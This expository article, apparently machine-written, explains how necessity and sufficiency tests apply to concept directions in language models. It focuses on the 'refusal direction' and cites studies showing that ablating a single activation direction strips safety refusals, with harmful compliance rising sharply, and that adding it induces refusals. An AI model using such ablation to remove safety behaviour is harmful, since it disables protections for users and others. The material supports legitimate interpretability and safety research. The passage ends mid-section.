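# Necessity and sufficiency tests of concept directions in language models

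## What do the two tests ask of a direction?

Researchers use necessity and sufficiency tests to find out whether a pattern in a language model's internal activity causes a behavior or merely accompanies it. The pattern is usually a *concept direction*, a vector that they think represents a concept (truth, sentiment, harmfulness) or a behavior such as refusing a request. In a necessity test, they remove the direction where the behavior normally occurs and measure how much of the behavior disappears. In a sufficiency test, they add the direction where the behavior is normally absent and measure how often it appears. Biologists have long run the same pair of experiments by disabling and then activating a gene or a group of neurons, and much of their debate about how to interpret the results also applies to language models.

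### Directions in the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In between, it computes with vectors. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one running vector at each token position, which researchers call the residual stream. This vector starts out as the token's embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for that token during training, and every layer reads it and adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update as two additions per layer:

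$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at position $i$ when layer $l$ begins. The attention term brings in information from that position and all earlier ones, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron) term, a small network, works on that position alone. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into next-token probabilities. The formula omits details such as normalization, but it shows why the residual stream is a convenient place to intervene: whatever an early layer contributes to the output has to travel through it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel.

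Concept directions rest on the hypothesis that the residual stream represents many concepts linearly. Under this hypothesis, the amount of a concept present in an activation $h$ (the residual stream at some layer and position) is the inner product $h \cdot v$, where $v$ is a vector of length 1 that represents the concept. The inner product is the sum of the products of matching entries. If $v$ represents "this request is harmful", $h \cdot v$ should be high on harmful requests and low on harmless ones.

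Candidate vectors come mostly from two methods. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations labeled with the concept. It learns one weight for each coordinate, and the weights together form a direction. The other, difference in means, needs no training. Researchers run the model on a set of prompts with the behavior, $D_+$, and a set without it, $D_-$, average the activations in each set and subtract:

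$$r = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{t \in D_+} h(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{t \in D_-} h(t)$$

Arditi and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions to compute the two averages. The length of $r$ is the distance between these averages, and dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $v$.

Probing and taking a difference in means both find correlations. As Zhao points out, a probe can track a concept that the model never uses, and a difference in means picks up everything that differs between the two prompt sets, including topic or sentence length if the researcher failed to match them. Researchers have to change the direction and observe the output to learn whether later layers use it.

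### Removing a component and adding a vector

The standard way to take a direction out is directional ablation, which deletes the part of $h$ that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The standard way to put one in is activation addition, with a number $\alpha$ that sets the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Subtracting the direction with a negative $\alpha$ is different from ablating it, because it subtracts the same amount from every activation, while ablation subtracts each activation's own component along the direction. For example, let $v = (1,0)$ and take activations from two prompts, $h = (3,4)$ and $h = (1,4)$. Their components along $v$ are 3 and 1. Ablation subtracts $3v$ from the first and $1v$ from the second, so both end up at $(0,4)$. Subtracting a fixed $3v$ from each gives $(0,4)$ for the first prompt and $(-2,4)$ for the second.

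On the first prompt the two operations give the same result. On the second, subtraction goes past zero and leaves a component of $-2$. If $v$ separates positive from negative sentiment, that component is a signal of negative sentiment, and later layers may react to it. The behavior could then vanish because the researcher introduced the opposite sentiment. Subtraction also preserves the difference of 2 between the two activations along $v$, so a later layer could in principle still use it to tell the prompts apart. Ablation sets both components to zero, which removes that difference at that layer and position.

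Ablation makes a choice of its own, though, because it sets the component to zero, and zero need not be the value that the model has when the concept is absent. Suppose ordinary prompts without the behavior have a component of about 1. Then zero is itself an unusual value. A more general form lets the researcher choose the replacement value $c$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v + c\,v$$

With $c = 1$, the activation $(3,4)$ becomes $(1,4)$. Setting $c$ to the average over prompts without the behavior moves the activation to a typical value along the direction. Taking $c$ from one other prompt gives a one-dimensional version of activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value on another prompt.

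Addition differs from all of these because it shifts the component by a fixed amount, whatever its starting value. Adding $2v$ turns $(1,4)$ into $(3,4)$ and $(3,4)$ into $(5,4)$. For a difference-in-means vector $r$, a natural strength is to add all of $r$, which moves the average activation without the behavior exactly to the average with it. Activations from individual prompts end up somewhere around that average.

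### What each result is relative to

A necessity test needs prompts on which the behavior occurs, so that ablating the direction can remove it, while a sufficiency test needs prompts on which the behavior doesn't occur, so that adding the direction can produce it. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests, but only 10 after ablation. Suppose it also refuses 2 of 100 harmless requests, but 90 after addition. The direction does well on both tests, but the two results come from different prompts and different operations.

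They also hold only for the prompts that the researcher tried. Zhao points out that a mechanistic explanation applies to a particular behavior and set of examples, so knowing why a model copies a name in one family of prompts does not explain why it declines unsafe requests. Neuroscientists have run into the same limit. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses the dentate gyrus, a brain area that several studies had found unnecessary for retrieving memories. Anyone who relied on those studies would have missed that activating the area could be sufficient for retrieval. On the paper's account, the earlier studies showed only that the area is unnecessary under a defined set of conditions.

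The choice of layers and positions matters as much. Ablating $v$ at layer 10 doesn't stop layer 11 from writing it back, because the update above is additive. For that reason, Arditi and colleagues, in their study of refusal, ablated the direction at every layer and token position. They added it at only one layer, across all positions. So when someone reports that a direction passed both tests, the two interventions may have covered quite different ranges of layers or positions.

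The result of a necessity test can also depend on how something is removed. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* describes how Ölveczky and his colleagues used a drug to briefly silence a songbird brain region called Nif. This badly disrupted the birds' songs, yet birds whose Nif is permanently destroyed can still sing. Ölveczky suggests that a sudden change in one region disturbs others, and so disrupts behaviors that don't normally depend on the first region. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, draw nearly the opposite lesson from such differences. They argue that other mechanisms can compensate during the days or weeks an animal takes to recover from a lesion, so a lesion may hide a contribution that brief silencing reveals. Either interpretation could be right in a given case. Directional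 ablation resembles brief silencing, since the model's weights were trained with the direction in place and do not adapt to its absence. If a behavior disappears after ablation, it might have depended on the direction, or the ablation might have disrupted later layers.

The sufficiency test has a corresponding problem with the choice of strength, $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ may have no effect and a very large one may ruin the text, so a failure at one strength is little evidence that the direction would fail at others.

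Finally, both tests require a definition of the behavior. Arditi and colleagues scored a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". They noted that this check does not measure whether the response is coherent or harmful, and added a second model to judge harmfulness. With the phrase check alone, an ablation that reduced the model to gibberish would score as a perfect necessity result, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases.

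### The four possible outcomes

With a threshold for how large an effect has to be, two tests give four outcomes.

| Outcome | Removing the direction | Supplying the direction | What it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | Behavior disappears | Behavior appears | The model produces the behavior by way of this direction. |
| Necessity only | Behavior disappears | Nothing happens | The behavior needs this direction together with something else. |
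| Sufficiency only | Behavior remains | Behavior appears | The direction can produce the behavior, but the model has another route to it. |
| Passes neither | Behavior remains | Nothing happens | The direction plays no part in the behavior. |

The two middle rows are familiar in genetics. Anderson and Sternberg describe genes that a process requires in combination, so each is necessary but not sufficient, and redundant genes that can each drive the process, so each is sufficient but not necessary. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, apply the same distinction to circuits in language models, which are sets of components that jointly perform a computation. A circuit is necessary but not sufficient if it is the only one that performs some step of a task, and sufficient but not necessary if it duplicates work done elsewhere. The first pattern corresponds to AND in logic and the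 second to OR.

Each row gives only what the results suggest at first sight. The last row's interpretation is the weakest, because a negative result can come from using the wrong layer or strength, or from a backup route combined with an addition that was too weak. Anderson and Sternberg say that negative results from genetic knockouts are hard to interpret for this kind of reason.

The necessity-only row is ambiguous in a different way, which they explain with a car. A car needs fuel to move, but it goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. Biologists call such a factor *permissive*. The accelerator is *instructive* because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so removal alone can't distinguish them. Similarly, a direction that the model needs to write coherent text at all would pass a necessity test for refusal and for almost any other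 behavior. Raising $\alpha$ gradually and checking whether the behavior grows with it tests whether the direction is instructive.

### Necessary and sufficient for what?

In logic, "necessary" and "sufficient" have a stricter meaning. If the statement "if P, then Q" holds, P is sufficient for Q and Q is necessary for P, with no exceptions. Grace Lindsay, in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, gives the example that being unmarried is necessary for being a bachelor, and knowing that someone is a bachelor is sufficient for knowing that he is unmarried. When P is both necessary and sufficient for Q, each is true exactly when the other is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only the people born within the sound of Bow Bells.

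Experiments on directions do not establish logical necessity or sufficiency. In the made-up example above, the model still refused 10 harmful requests after ablation. A single such refusal would refute logical necessity, but experimental results come in degrees, and a drop from 95 refusals to 10 is a strong result. Logical sufficiency fails too, because the model still answered 10 harmless requests after the direction was added.

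Biologists have argued over this gap at length. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, call the usual practice "misapplied-N&S" and blame it for erroneous conclusions, especially in neuroscience. They object mainly to the word "sufficient", because switching on one neuron may be enough to trigger an effect without being enough to carry out all of it, according to a passage quoted in Neurocritic (2018), *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*. They prefer "indispensable and inducing", or better still a full statement of what the experiment can and cannot support. Gomez-Marin objects more sharply in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior* that the experiment identifies what is sufficient for the *experimenter* to do, given an animal in which everything else is already at work.

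Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists never meant the words in the logical sense. They write that for some 70 years the words have been shorthand for the results of removing or adding a gene's function, under two different experimental conditions, and that nobody who calls a gene sufficient believes it would work alone in a test tube. This defense of the vocabulary seems right, but the shorthand works only for readers who can supply the conditions, and Lindsay argues that for complex behaviors researchers themselves seldom know them all. As she puts it, "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim." The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since Anderson and Sternberg also welcome qualified statements and mainly object to having to fit them into every abstract.

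They concede that when researchers stimulate and silence a whole population of neurons, different neurons may account for the two results, so "necessary and sufficient" may describe the population but no single neuron in it. The same problem may arise for a concept direction, even though it looks like a single unit. According to Zhao, networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, so a component along one vector can contain traces of several features. If $v$ overlaps with two features, ablating $v$ could stop the behavior by damaging the first, while adding $v$ could start the behavior by strengthening the second.

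Chang and Bergen use a stricter sense of "sufficient" than researchers use for directions. They argue that experiments inside a complete model cannot establish sufficiency, because the part under study may depend on computation elsewhere in the model. They say the part should also induce the behavior when added to a minimal circuit that researchers already understand. They studied bigram prediction, which means guessing the next token from the current one alone, and searched for small sets of parameters that could still do this with the other parameters set to zero. In Pythia 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings were enough to match a true bigram model's predictions closely (a correlation of 0.959). This reduced network still kept the full model's embeddings and normalization parameters. Activation addition is a much weaker test, because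 every layer stays in place and the rest of the model still has to turn the added vector into words.

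## What does it prove when a direction passes both tests?

The best-known direction that passes both tests is the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues found one in each of the 13 open chat models they tested, which have 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and come from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They call the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal. Later researchers reproduced the finding that it controls refusal, but they also found many other directions that do.

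### Choosing the direction

After a user's request, a chat model processes a few fixed tokens that mark where the request ends and the reply begins. Arditi and colleagues computed a difference in means at each of these positions in every layer, so a model with 32 layers and five such tokens would have 160 candidate vectors.

To compare the candidates they needed a quick measure of refusal. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They added up the probabilities of these tokens at the start of the reply to get $P$, and took the log-odds:

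$$m = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

When $m$ is zero, a refusal opening is exactly as likely as all other openings together. Positive values mean that refusal is more likely.

They then ran both interventions with every candidate, on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation instructions. From the vectors that met three conditions, they chose the one with the lowest average $m$ on harmful instructions after ablation. Adding the vector had to bring the average $m$ on harmless instructions above zero. Ablating it had to leave the model's next-token probabilities on harmless instructions nearly unchanged. It also had to come from the first 80% of the layers, because ablating a vector from the last layers might only stop the model from outputting a word like "I".

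The condition on addition was easy to meet, so directions that passed could differ widely in their effect on this validation measure. The average $m$ after addition was 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only 0.13 in Llama-3 70B. If every prompt had the average value, the probability of a refusal opening would be above 99.9% in the smaller model and about 53% in the larger one.

### What happened to refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested the directions on 100 new harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, and 100 new harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and few of the harmless ones. The paper's bar charts show that, in all 13 models, ablation lowered refusal on the harmful instructions and addition raised it on the harmless ones.

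They also report that under ablation in Llama-3 8B, the share of replies with a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, and the share that a second model judged safe fell from 97% to 15%. The two measures differ partly because a reply can be harmless without being a refusal, for example when the model corrects a false claim that the user asked it to defend. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each rate is at most 5 percentage points, so chance can't explain drops of this size.

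The direction does not seem necessary for coherent text in general. Llama-3 8B scored 65.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 65.0 with the direction removed. It could still repeat a stock refusal sentence when asked to, so the ablation had not just blocked the words. Removing the direction did lower scores on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, in all 13 models (from 51.7 to 48.3 in this one). Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions touch on sensitive topics, where a model with safety training may well answer differently.

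Ablation acted at every layer, but addition acted at only one. Suppose the vector comes from layer 10. If adding it there causes refusals, then later layers turn a larger component along the vector at layer 10 into a refusal. Ablation also changes layers 1 to 9, as well as anything later layers write along the same vector, perhaps for other purposes. The loss of refusal could therefore come from a different layer than the one where addition worked.

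Subtracting the vector at the single layer is a closer counterpart to addition, and Arditi and colleagues tried this too. The refusal score of Llama-3 8B again fell to 1%, which makes it more plausible that one layer accounts for both results. But subtraction disturbed the model more. On the model's own replies to harmless instructions, its prediction loss (a measure of how poorly it predicts a text) rose from 0.195 to 0.441 under subtraction, but only to 0.213 under ablation. This is probably because subtraction pushes the component past zero on harmless prompts, which have little of it to begin with.

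### Selecting on the outcome

Arditi and colleagues chose their vector by its performance under ablation and addition, so some success on the validation prompts was built in. Testing it on new prompts addresses one part of this problem. The best of 160 candidates might do well on 32 validation prompts by luck, but that luck would not carry over to 100 new ones.

Testing on new prompts doesn't show how many of the rejected candidates would also have passed. The new prompts widened the range of requests only a little, since the harmless ones came from the same dataset as those used to compute the vector. Arditi and colleagues also filtered out harmful instructions that the model tended to answer and harmless ones that it tended to refuse. Both tests need prompts selected this way, but the filter restricts the result to clear cases. Even in clear cases, the wording around the request matters.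 After the direction was removed, Llama-2 models refused far more often when their system prompt told them to avoid harmful content.

Some evidence for sufficiency does not depend on this selection. In April 2024 the team posted a preview of the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. There they chose the direction only by how well ablating it prevented refusal, but it still induced refusal on harmless instructions when they set its component to the average value on harmful ones. Because they had not picked the vector for this second test, its success is better evidence of a common mechanism than if they had picked it for both.

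### How many directions pass?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions without averaging activations. They began with a random vector, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vector step by step with gradient descent to minimize a sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{abl}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}} + \lambda_{\text{add}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}} + \lambda_{\text{ret}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$$

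$\mathcal{L}_{\text{abl}}$ is low when the model answers harmful prompts after ablation, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{add}}$ is low when it refuses harmless prompts after addition. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ret}}$ penalizes any change that ablation makes to replies on harmless prompts. The $\lambda$ weights set the balance among these terms. In effect, the search selects directions for passing the two tests and a check on side effects.

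The resulting vectors did about as well as difference-in-means vectors under ablation and induced refusal more effectively. Ablating them also lowered TruthfulQA scores less. In Gemma 2 2B, the score fell from 55.8 to 47.8 when the difference-in-means vector was ablated, but only to 51.4 with the optimized vector. Across seven models, the drop was 40% smaller on average with the optimized vectors. So the difference-in-means vector seems to include some components that have little to do with refusal.

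Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call *concept cones*. They optimized a set of perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ so that every combination with non-negative weights would control refusal:

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

With two basis vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. The weights can't be negative because a negative weight would work against refusal. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone, ablated each one and had a judge model score the replies to harmful prompts. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The weakest sampled directions performed much worse in cones with more dimensions, especially in smaller models, so "every direction in the cone" describes the training goal more accurately than the results. But even a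 two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, so passing both tests doesn't show that a direction is the model's only refusal direction.

Two perpendicular directions can both pass the two tests even if the model has only one mechanism for refusing. For example, suppose later layers add up two coordinates of the activation, and the model refuses when the sum exceeds 4. A harmful prompt gives $(3,3)$, with a sum of 6. Ablating along $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,3)$, so the sum drops to 3 and the model no longer refuses. Ablating along $(0,1)$ has the same effect. A harmless prompt gives $(0,0)$, and adding 5 along either axis makes the model refuse. Both directions therefore pass both tests, but the model uses only the sum, which is represented by the direction $(1,1)$.

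Wollschläger and colleagues had their own reason to distrust perpendicularity. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means vector, and ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. Removing a direction early on changes what later layers compute, and so what they write along other directions. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Two directions $a$ and $b$ meet it if, at every layer $l$,

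$$\cos(x^{(l)}, a) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-b},\, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, b) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-a},\, b)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{-b}$ is the activation when $b$ has been ablated. The cosine is the inner product divided by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, so the criterion requires that ablating one direction does not change how strongly the other is present.

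They added a penalty for violations of independence and found several directions that were approximately independent of the difference-in-means vector and of one another. Each reduced refusal more than a random vector did, but each additional direction had a smaller effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together worked better, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means vector. Ablating several difference-in-means vectors from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. They conclude that refusal has multiple independent mechanisms.

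There is good evidence that refusal has several separate *inputs*, but it is less certain that these are separate mechanisms. In the example with the sum, removing the first coordinate leaves the second at 3, so neither affects the other, and removing both lowers the sum further than removing one. Two independent inputs to a single decision would therefore produce much the same results as two separate mechanisms. The search was also biased towards similarity, because Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target replies by ablating or adding the difference-in-means vector. They acknowledge that using the same targets throughout may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

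### Directions for different kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than safety, such as when a request is too vague or needs an ability the model lacks. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. They studied versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

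Despite this, adding any of them had much the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the benign ones. Adding the direction for unanswerable, indeterminate requests to Gemma made it refuse 99% of the harmful prompts and 90% of the benign ones. With the direction for requests to assist with crime, it refused every prompt. Differences are hard to see when rates are this close to 100%, but Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off across directions at lower strengths, though some of the non-safety directions took effect a little more gradually. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing context, which a yes-or-no refusal score doesn't measure.

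Part of the similarity is geometric, because with a cosine of 0.5, adding 10 units along one direction also adds 5 along the other. Joad and colleagues found further overlap using sparse autoencoders, which break each activation down into a small number of active features. For each of 11 categories of refusal, they kept the 1,000 features most strongly associated with it. In a middle layer of Gemma, 517 features were on all 11 lists. Adding a random set of features instead had a much weaker and less regular effect, so not every strong push produces refusals.

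Ablation showed clearer differences between the directions. Removing a safety-derived direction nearly eliminated refusals on several safety categories, but the model still refused about 30–50% of vague requests, requests beyond its abilities and requests that treat it as a person. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusal much more broadly.

A rough calculation suggests why addition is so undiscriminating. For small changes, the effect of adding $\alpha v$ on the output is approximately

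$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

where $o$ contains the model's scores for the possible next tokens and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of these scores with respect to the activation. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this approximation to argue that behavior alone can't single out one vector. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $J(v + v_0) = Jv$, and adding $v + v_0$ has the same effect as adding $v$. The argument has limits. $J$ varies from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ has to be without effect on all of them, and the approximation gets worse as the additions get larger.

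Their experiments are weaker than the argument. For five traits in two models, they compared the difference-in-means vector with a vector along the main axis of variation in the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. But the effects would also be similar if neither vector did anything. The sentiment pair, with a cosine of −0.54, may be such a case, because effective vectors that point partly in opposite directions should normally push sentiment in opposite ways.

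Under the same approximation, ablating a unit vector $v$ changes the output by $-(h \cdot v)Jv$. The extra factor $h \cdot v$ measures how much of the direction the prompt itself produced. Ablation can therefore distinguish vectors that have the same effect when added, which fits what Joad and colleagues found. Ablation narrows the set of candidates, though the cones show that many can remain.

### Control over refusal, and what the direction represents

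Passing both tests shows that researchers can reduce the behavior and produce it by changing activations along the direction, on prompts like the ones they tried. This is well supported for refusal. The tests don't establish that the model normally computes this quantity and that later layers use it to determine whether to refuse. Joad and colleagues make this distinction, saying that their interventions test "representational relevance" rather than causal mediation.

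The name "refusal direction" may be misleading. Arditi and colleagues compared four chat models with their base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. In the base models, the direction already had a high cosine similarity with activations on harmful prompts and a low one with activations on harmless prompts. They suggest that safety training uses an existing representation. If so, that representation stood for something else before the training, most likely harmfulness. The induced refusals are also consistent with this, since Gemma 7B with the vector added refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying it "can be dangerous".

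A direction for harmfulness would pass both tests for refusal, because removing it takes away the model's usual reason to refuse, and adding it to a harmless request supplies one. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* says that it is not known what its directions represent, and names "harm" and "danger" as possibilities. Requests that a model refuses for reasons other than harm help distinguish the two interpretations. Removing a general refusal direction should affect those refusals too, whereas removing a harm direction should affect them much less. When Joad and colleagues removed a safety-derived direction, the refusals that remained were mostly of this kind, which favors the harm interpretation, or at least something narrower than refusal in general.

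## Why can one test succeed where the other fails?

A necessity test and a sufficiency test can disagree whenever a behavior depends on more than one signal. A made-up model with two signals can produce every possible pair of test results. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the components of an activation along two perpendicular directions, and suppose a researcher tests the first direction. Prompts without the behavior give $(0,0)$, prompts with it give $(2,2)$, and the behavior occurs when some combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceeds 1.

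### Two signals and a threshold

Suppose the behavior occurs when $\max(x_1, x_2) > 1$, so either signal can produce it alone, as in a logical OR. Ablating $x_1$ turns $(2,2)$ into $(0,2)$. The larger signal is still 2, so the behavior continues and $x_1$ fails the necessity test. But on a prompt without the behavior, adding 2 to $x_1$ turns $(0,0)$ into $(2,0)$. The behavior appears, so $x_1$ passes the sufficiency test.

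If the behavior depends on the smaller signal instead, both results reverse, because the behavior now requires both signals, as in a logical AND. Ablating $x_1$ makes the smaller signal 0, which stops the behavior. Adding 2 to $x_1$ when both signals are zero gives $(2,0)$. The smaller signal is still 0, so the behavior does not occur, and adding 200 would not change that.

Neural networks do much of their computation by adding signals, so the test results can depend on the starting values and on how much is added. Suppose the behavior occurs when $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$, and prompts with the behavior give $(1,1)$. Ablating $x_1$ lowers the sum from 2 to 1 and stops the behavior. Starting from $(0,0)$, adding 1 to $x_1$ brings it to its natural value on those prompts, but the sum is only 1 and the behavior doesn't occur. Adding 2 produces the behavior. On prompts that give $(2,2)$, the behavior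 would survive the ablation because the sum would still be 2.

| Signals on prompts with the behavior | Sum after ablating $x_1$ | Amount added to $x_1$ from zero | Sum after adding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | 1, behavior stops | 1 | 1, nothing happens | Necessity only |
| $(1,1)$ | 1, behavior stops | 2 | 2, behavior appears | Passes both |
| $(2,2)$ | 2, behavior remains | 1 | 1, nothing happens | Passes neither |
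| $(2,2)$ | 2, behavior remains | 2 | 2, behavior appears | Sufficiency only |

All four rows describe the same mechanism with the same threshold, so a result like "necessary but not sufficient" can reflect the choice of prompts and strength as much as the way the model combines its signals. In the earlier example of a model that refuses when two coordinates sum to more than 4, both directions passed both tests only because the added amount was 5. Adding 3, the amount a harmful prompt supplied, would have failed the sufficiency test.

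Researchers could increase a vector's strength until the sufficiency test succeeds, but a large enough vector may work for reasons that have little to do with its direction. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes tests with steering vectors much larger than the natural changes in the models' activations. Each vector was meant to make the model perform a particular word task. In a Llama model, the right vector had a normalized effect of 0.824, and four comparison vectors of the same length had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.544, and three of the comparison vectors had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. A random vector had an effect of only 0.175, so direction still mattered somewhat in Qwen, but the sufficiency test did not show that the right vector's effect was specific to its direction.

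In the toy model, ablating $x_1$ on a prompt with the behavior leaves only $x_2$, and adding the natural amount of $x_2$ on a prompt without the behavior produces the same state. So $x_1$ is unnecessary exactly when $x_2$ is sufficient. In a real model, $x_2$ stands for everything else in the activation that differs between the two prompts. If a direction fails the necessity test, this remainder can produce the behavior without it. At its natural strength, a direction therefore passes both tests only if it can produce the behavior alone and the remainder can't.

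This equivalence is exact only when the researcher compares a matched pair of prompts, takes every replacement value from one of them, and intervenes at all positions of a single layer. Tests of concept directions usually don't meet these conditions. For instance, they may ablate the direction at every layer but add it at only one.

### Patching in each direction

Activation patching comes closer to the strict version because it takes its replacement values from actual runs of the model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) starts with a *clean* prompt that produces the behavior and a similar *corrupted* prompt that doesn't. Noising copies an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behavior. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted run to test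 whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior.

Noising a component (giving it its corrupted value in a clean run) and denoising it (restoring its clean value in a corrupted run) can give different results. If a component C fires only when both A and B do, noising either A or B breaks the behavior, but denoising A alone has no effect because B still has its corrupted value. If C needs only one of them, denoising either one restores the behavior, but noising either one alone has no effect because the other is still clean. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components, and which ones depends on the circuit's logic, which the researcher doesn't yet know.

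The order of computation can produce the same disagreement. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer then combines the two words to predict "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the prediction, so all of them are necessary. Of these, only the neuron restores the prediction when denoised, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising the head supplies "Nobel" to a position that holds a random word instead of "Peace".

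A direction from a late layer can pass both tests because it comes after the point where the signals combine. An early-layer direction may fail the sufficiency test even if it is just as important to the behavior.

A null result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the patched activation lacks the relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, patches activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". If the answer doesn't move from Rome towards Paris, the paper concludes that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". That is one possible explanation, but in the Nobel example the head's output carries information that the model needs, and patching it fails only because "Peace" is missing.

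Changing the corrupted prompt can fix this. If the corrupted prompts replace "Nobel" with a random word and keep "Peace", restoring the head's output completes the pair and brings back "Prize". The head is now sufficient, although neither it nor the model has changed. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small differences between prompts when exploring a circuit, partly because small differences make denoising more sensitive. Similarly, adding a direction to the activations is more likely to produce a behavior on prompts that already contain most of what the behavior requires.

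### When the measure has a threshold

The same change in log-odds can have a large or small effect on a model's output probabilities, depending on where it starts. Suppose adding a direction raises the log-odds of a refusal by 2. If they rise from −1 to 1, the probability of refusal goes from 27% to 73%, but if they rise from −6 to −4, it only goes from 0.2% to 1.8%. Removing the direction can also have little visible effect. A drop from 6 to 4 lowers the probability from 99.8% to 98.2%, so a researcher who counted refusals would probably call the direction unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer measures that are roughly linear in the model's raw scores, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers. They consider yes-or-no measures more suitable for confirming a finished hypothesis.

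Thresholds also make partial results ambiguous. In a replication of Arditi and colleagues' refusal experiment, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that ablation lowered refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. Ablation may have weakened refusal by a similar amount on every prompt, or the direction may have been fully necessary on most prompts and unnecessary on the rest, like a mixture of the $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$ prompts in the table. Either could produce the same overall rate, and distinguishing them requires a graded measure of refusal on each prompt before and after ablation.

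*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar partial result for a different behavior, in which replies "derail". The paper's direction was sufficient to produce derailed replies. Ablating it at all 80 layers removed most of them, but 9 of 50 replies still derailed in one split of the data and 5 of 50 in the other. Ablating a random direction changed the text of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies in the two splits but did not stop the derailing, so disturbing the model was not enough to prevent it. The direction evidently contributes to derailing but is not always necessary for it.

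### Sufficient but not necessary

The clearest evidence of this pattern comes from refusals with different causes. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many directions it takes to control refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. It compares refusals that come from safety training with refusals in "general contexts", where the prompt tells the model to turn down every request.

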